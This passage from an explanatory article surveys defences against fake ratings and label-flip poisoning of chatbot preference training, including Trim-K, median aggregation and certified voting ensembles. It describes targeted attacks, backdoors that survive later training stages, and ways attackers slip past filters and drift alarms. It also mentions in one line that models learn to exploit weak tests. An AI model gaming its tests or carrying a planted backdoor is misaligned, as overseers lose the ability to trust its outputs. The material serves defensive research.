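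Requiring a second, independent sign of fraud before removing an account would protect real users. If a second detector had the same error rates and the company removed only accounts that both flagged, it would remove about 9,025 fake accounts and 99 real ones. But 975 fakes would remain, nearly twice as many as with one detector. Real detectors also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit to real users would be smaller.

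A company that only wants clean training data can leave out the ratings from all 19,400 flagged accounts without banning anyone, and lose just 1% of its real users' feedback. That loss matters little if the errors are spread evenly, but *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that filters may remove more legitimate data from some sources than from others. People who use screen readers or share an internet connection might trigger a detector more often. *TraceGuard* also cautions against treating a removal as proof of bad intent.

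### When the bot works for a real user

Many detectors assume that automated activity is unwanted. That assumption is becoming less useful as people let AI agents shop, write code and run accounts for them, since an agent can accurately pass on its owner's opinion. A detector that looks only for automation can also miss dishonest ratings from paid humans.

Choudhary and colleagues favour a separate category for agents and point to Cloudflare's Signed Agents system, which lets an agent identify itself cryptographically so that a website can apply its own rules or limits. Websites still have to recognise unidentified agents by their behaviour, and attackers have little reason to identify theirs.

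A company could keep feedback from declared agents separate from feedback from people and decide what to learn from each. When an agent keeps a coding assistant's edit, that may be useful evidence that the code works, but an agent's thumbs up for a chatbot's tone may show only what another language model rates highly.

Some attacks will get past any of these checks, so companies also need records that let them investigate later. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated feedback and altered usage data among the ways to poison a running application. It argues that developers should expect such attacks as a normal part of operation and keep detailed logs. If a company stores the account, time, prompt and model version with each rating, it can trace a false claim the model has learned back to the ratings that taught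 it, including ratings from accounts that looked normal at the time.

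## Training that limits the damage from fakes

If a careful attacker gets a few hundred fake ratings past every filter, the company can still limit what those ratings change. It can cap each account's contribution, give less weight to the ratings that could do the most harm, train in a way that allows for some false labels, and test each new model before release.

### Capping what one account can do

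Suppose 20 honest users give a thumbs down to a chatbot's answer on an obscure topic, and an attacker gives it 200 thumbs up. The company then counts only one rating per account on each topic.

| Source of the 200 fakes | Fakes counted | Fake share of the ratings, without the cap | Fake share, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account | 1 | 91% | 5% |
| 20 accounts | 20 | 91% | 50% |
| 200 accounts | 200 | 91% | 91% |

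The cap almost eliminates the attack when it comes from one account but has no effect when it comes from 200, so it depends on personhood credentials or other evidence that the accounts belong to different people.

A company can also cap how far each account can move a score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues designed a voting system in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) for large collections in which most items get few votes. They prove that no voter can change any item's score by more than a small amount set by the operator. If that amount is 0.01 points, 200 accounts can still move a score by up to 2 points. The cap applies to honest voters too, so a strict cap weakens the first honest votes on a new item.

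Another option is to replace averages with medians. If five raters give politeness weights of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the average is 21.6 but the median is 2. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single rater who exaggerates to pull a model towards their own taste can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. To counter this, they estimate a separate reward function for each rater and take the median of each parameter.

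The median rule doesn't completely remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and his co-authors also prove that any method that does remove it completely may, in the worst case, give *k* raters only 1/*k* of the benefit they would get from the best possible model. Under their assumptions, the incentive left by the median rule shrinks as each rater compares more answers, so the rule suits paid annotators better than chatbot users, most of whom rarely rate anything. If fake raters outnumber honest ones, say by 200 to 20, the fakes determine the median.

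### Making honesty pay

Some researchers try to give raters a reason to be honest. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a navigation app that asks drivers which of two AI-written traffic reports is right. Every driver starts with the same weight. The app later checks the answers against road sensors and gives more weight to accurate drivers.

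Hao and Duan prove that drivers who want lasting influence do best by answering honestly. The total loss from not knowing the best driver in advance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. With the other weighting schemes they examined, the average loss may never fall towards zero.

An attacker who cares about only one question could answer hundreds of others honestly so that the scheme gives their answers more weight, then lie on that one. The scheme also needs a correct answer to check against, so it can't handle judgments such as whether a joke is funny, which no sensor can measure. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using the gap in quality between two models to decide how much to trust an unvetted user's choices. An attacker could pass that check too by choosing carefully on every topic except the target.

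*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that encourage honest answers on matters of taste, where nobody can verify them. One kind pays people when their answers agree, but a person running 200 accounts can make them all give the same answer.

### Removing the ratings that could do the most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai, who showed that a flipped label has a fixed effect in a simplified version of DPO, built a defence on the same property in October 2026. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* calls it Trim-K. It has four steps:

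1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers, ψ, and calculate an impact score for each pair:

$$s_i=\beta\,\big\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\big\rVert$$

   Two nearly identical answers get a score close to zero, because swapping the winner and loser would barely change the training.

2. Rank the pairs by score. The score is the same whichever answer won, so flipping a label doesn't change the ranking.
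3. Choose *K*, an upper limit on the number of false labels, and remove the *K* pairs with the highest scores.
4. Train with ordinary DPO on the rest.

Trim-K doesn't try to identify false labels. It removes the pairs on which a false label would do the most harm, including many honest ones. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of those ranked *K* or higher. A pair at rank *r* gets the weight

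$$w=e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$$

With *K* = 3 and τ = 1, the top three pairs get weights of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37, and all others keep a weight of 1. A larger τ makes the method more like ordinary DPO.

#### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose there are *N* pairs, at most *K* of them flipped. Let δ be the highest score that remains after trimming and *S* the sum of the removed scores. The researchers prove that the average training update differs from the one on clean data by at most

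$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}+\frac{K\delta+S}{N}$$

The first term covers false labels that survive the trimming, and the second covers the loss of honest data. For 1,000 pairs and *K* = 10, with ten scores of 1.5 and the next highest at 0.5, the limit is 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025.

Without any defence, ten flips could change the average update by at most *S*/*N*, or 0.015. The formula for Trim-K always gives a larger number, because it adds two other terms to *S*/*N*. It therefore doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments. The actual loss from removing honest pairs may be much smaller than the formula allows, but a company can't measure it without knowing which labels are honest.

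#### Results with 30% of labels flipped

The researchers trained simple models on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts after flipping 48,000 of the labels. They chose which labels to flip in one of three ways: at random, by highest impact score, or so that the flips together pushed the model towards a particular target. The table shows how far each model ended up from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data (0 means no difference).

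Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last four rows are earlier methods. Noise-corrected DPO and Dr.DPO are meant for noisy labels, while WDPO and KLDPO are meant for training data that differ from the data the model will handle in use.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
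| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

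Trim-K achieved its best result, 0.018, against an attack on exactly the pairs it removes. In the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. About a quarter of the remaining labels were false, and it had also removed nearly 28,000 honest pairs, so it did worse than no defence.

The penalty made much more difference than the trimming. Under the targeted attack, it reduced ordinary DPO's distance from the clean model from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only to 0.118. WDPO did slightly better than both, but it ended up almost as far from the clean model without an attack as with one. A model that stays close to its starting point learns less from all ratings, including honest ones.

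In another experiment, the researchers used 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and varied the size of the targeted attack. At attack sizes of 20% and 30%, both trimming methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO. At 5%, every version with the penalty did worse than ordinary DPO, because the defence changed the model more than the attack did. An attacker with a few hundred ratings among a million would control far less than 5%. However, they would probably target one narrow topic, and these experiments measured changes across all topics.

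#### Choosing the wrong *K*

The guarantee applies only if *K* is at least the number of false labels, but if *K* is too large, the company discards honest data unnecessarily. With *K* set to 48,000 and no attack, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the clean model and Soft-Trim-K 0.007.

The researchers also fixed the attack at 20% and tried values of *K* from 0% to 32% of the data. They picked the best value by comparing each model with one trained on clean data, which a real company under attack wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best *K* was zero (no trimming) in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, *K* mattered little, and both trimming methods beat ordinary DPO at every value.

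These results and guarantees apply only to the simplified version of DPO. In a chatbot's neural network, a ranking made at the start of training can become outdated.

### Why corrections for random error fail

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. It assumes that each label has the same chance, ε, of being wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its formula:

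$$L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.3, each vote for answer A counts as 1.75 votes for A and −0.75 for B. Suppose 100 people prefer A, but 30 of their votes flip at random, leaving 70 for A and 30 for B. The corrected total for A is 1.75 × 70 − 0.75 × 30 = 100, and the total for B is 0, which matches the original votes.

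Now suppose there are ten topics with 100 votes each, and an attacker flips every vote on three of them. The overall error rate is still 30%, but on each attacked topic all 100 votes are now for B. The correction turns them into 175 for B and −75 for A. This strengthens the false votes, because the correction treats agreement among them as evidence that they are right.

Dr.DPO fails for a different reason. It gives less weight to ratings that the model fits badly, which helps if those ratings are isolated mistakes. But once a model starts to learn from coordinated false ratings, the honest ratings that contradict them become the ones it fits badly, so Dr.DPO gives those less weight instead.

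*PORT* (2026) lists other variants. One discards pairs of answers that a separate reward model scores too similarly, which works only if the attacker hasn't poisoned that model. Another limits the influence of outliers, which works only if false ratings are unusual, and they may not be on an obscure topic.

### Training for the worst case

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates methods that assume a particular kind of error from those that train the model for the worst data within some distance of what the company collected. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) apply worst-case training at three levels. Their method gives more weight to groups of users whose preferences the model fits badly, makes small changes to the numerical form of the prompts, and assumes that a fraction ρ of the label on each pair might be wrong.

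Only the last of these was active in their poisoning test. If *m* is the margin by which the model prefers the winning answer, the worst-case loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin. With ρ between 0 and ½, this loss is lowest at

$$m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.1, the best margin is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the winner. Training doesn't push the model's confidence above that level, however many identical ratings the data contains. But if all the ratings on a topic are false, training can still push the model to 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

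Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in a set of artificial preferences and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the data. Every method got worse as the share of false labels rose. Noise-corrected DPO did best against random flips, as it had in the Reddit experiment. When the attacker flipped the clearest preferences, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

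Every method was tuned on clean data, an advantage that a company under attack might not have. Neither attack focused on a single topic. The group-level part of TPO could also backfire if it were active, because a cluster of fake ratings that contradicts everyone else might look like a group the model serves badly.

### Guarantees from a vote among models

A certified bound is a proof that no attack below a given size can change a particular result. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, obtain one by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and having the models vote on every token. A false rating sits in only one part, so at worst it controls one vote. If the leading token has *V*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *V*<sub>2</sub>, then *k* changed ratings cannot alter the outcome as long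 as

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

When 20 models choose a token by a vote of 15 to 5, four false ratings cannot change the choice. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against only nine false ratings, far fewer than the 200 in the chatbot experiment.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference data with three small language models. With a run-off voting rule, they could certify the first token of an answer against nine changes for 42% to 62% of prompts. On average, the certified part of an answer was only about one token long. Their guarantees were stronger for specific harmful replies. If an attacker had to use the same nine changes on a batch of 100 prompts, the first token was safe in 93% to 99% of cases.

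Voting also helped against an attack much larger than the proof covers. In one test with 10% of the preference data poisoned, a normally trained model mentioned the car company Tesla as the attacker wanted 49% of the time. When 20 models voted, the rate was 6%. Each of the 20 had seen only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which may explain the improvement.

More models give stronger guarantees but take longer to run. In a test on choosing software tools, 500 models trained on example answers instead of preferences could typically withstand 249 changes among 50,000 examples. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer models by calculating how much a false label can change each one, but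 its main results are for image classifiers.

A company could put all of an account's ratings in the same part of the data. Then 200 fake ratings from one account would affect only one vote, and the guarantee would depend on the number of fake accounts instead of the number of fake ratings.

### Rewards that need no ratings

A computer can check the answers to some tasks, for example by running tests on a coding assistant's work or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Sanderson and colleagues point to group relative policy optimisation, a training method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the ones that score best on such checks. This stage uses no human preferences, so fake ratings can't poison it. An attacker can still poison the example answers used in earlier training, as well as the answers generated during this stage if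 outsiders' computers produce them.

The checks cover only what their designers thought to test. The insecure code in the chatbot experiment ran normally, so it would have passed a test of its output. Models can also learn to exploit weak tests. No automatic test can establish whether people find an explanation clear or a reply kind, so a company that wants to know this still has to ask people.

A company could use tests to reward correctness and ratings only to adjust style. But training on ratings for a friendly tone can also reward whatever claims the friendly answers contain.

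### Checking each new model

A release test can stop a poisoned model from reaching users, but only if the test includes the affected prompts. Suppose an attack changes the answers to one prompt in 100,000. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has less than a 10% chance of including any of the affected prompts.

The company can narrow the search because it knows which topics the new ratings cover. It could train a second model without the ratings on a suspicious topic and compare its answers with the first model's. Doing this for every topic would be expensive, so it makes most sense where ratings have suddenly increased or a few accounts supplied most of them.

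It is safer to compare each new model with a fixed older one, because comparing it only with the previous model can miss gradual changes. If a test raises an alarm when a product's recommendation rate rises by three percentage points, an attacker who adds one point per update could add ten points in ten updates without triggering it. At the pace of Cursor's Tab updates, ten updates would take less than a day.

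Testing after each stage of training can be misleading too, because a backdoor that seems to have gone can return at a later stage. When Sanderson and colleagues added a third stage to their experiment, the order mattered. Clean DPO in the second stage largely suppressed a backdoor planted through the example answers, and a poisoned reward model did not revive it afterwards. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the last stage. The researchers recommend auditing the whole process, which for a product that learns continuously means repeating old tests after each update.

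### The cost to honest minorities

Many of these defences treat unusual ratings as suspicious, but honest people with unusual preferences produce them too. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, counts incorrect labels as a kind of minority preference and tries to correct the "negative influence" of both. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) learns what a cultural minority wants by discarding the group's ratings that agree with a general reward model and keeping those that disagree. The second method could therefore rely most on honest ratings that the first would treat as noise.

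The defences differ in how they affect raters with minority views. Trim-K removes comparisons between very different answers, whichever answer won, so it doesn't single out unusual opinions. Dr.DPO reduces the weight of ratings that contradict what the model has learned, and those ratings are more likely to come from people outside the majority. Taking a median can discard a minority's preference entirely, even if almost half of the raters share it.

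Fake ratings make it harder to learn what minorities think even without these defences. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating spam from genuine disagreement. In simulations, the method's estimates of a minority's opinions became less accurate as spam increased, and smaller groups needed more ratings per item. If a group makes up 10% of raters and three people rate each item, 73% of items get no rating from that group. With 15 raters per item, 21% still get none.

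A company could train a separate reward model for each group, so that the majority's ratings don't outweigh everyone else's. But a small group supplies few honest ratings, so an attacker who claims to belong to it needs fewer fakes to outnumber them.
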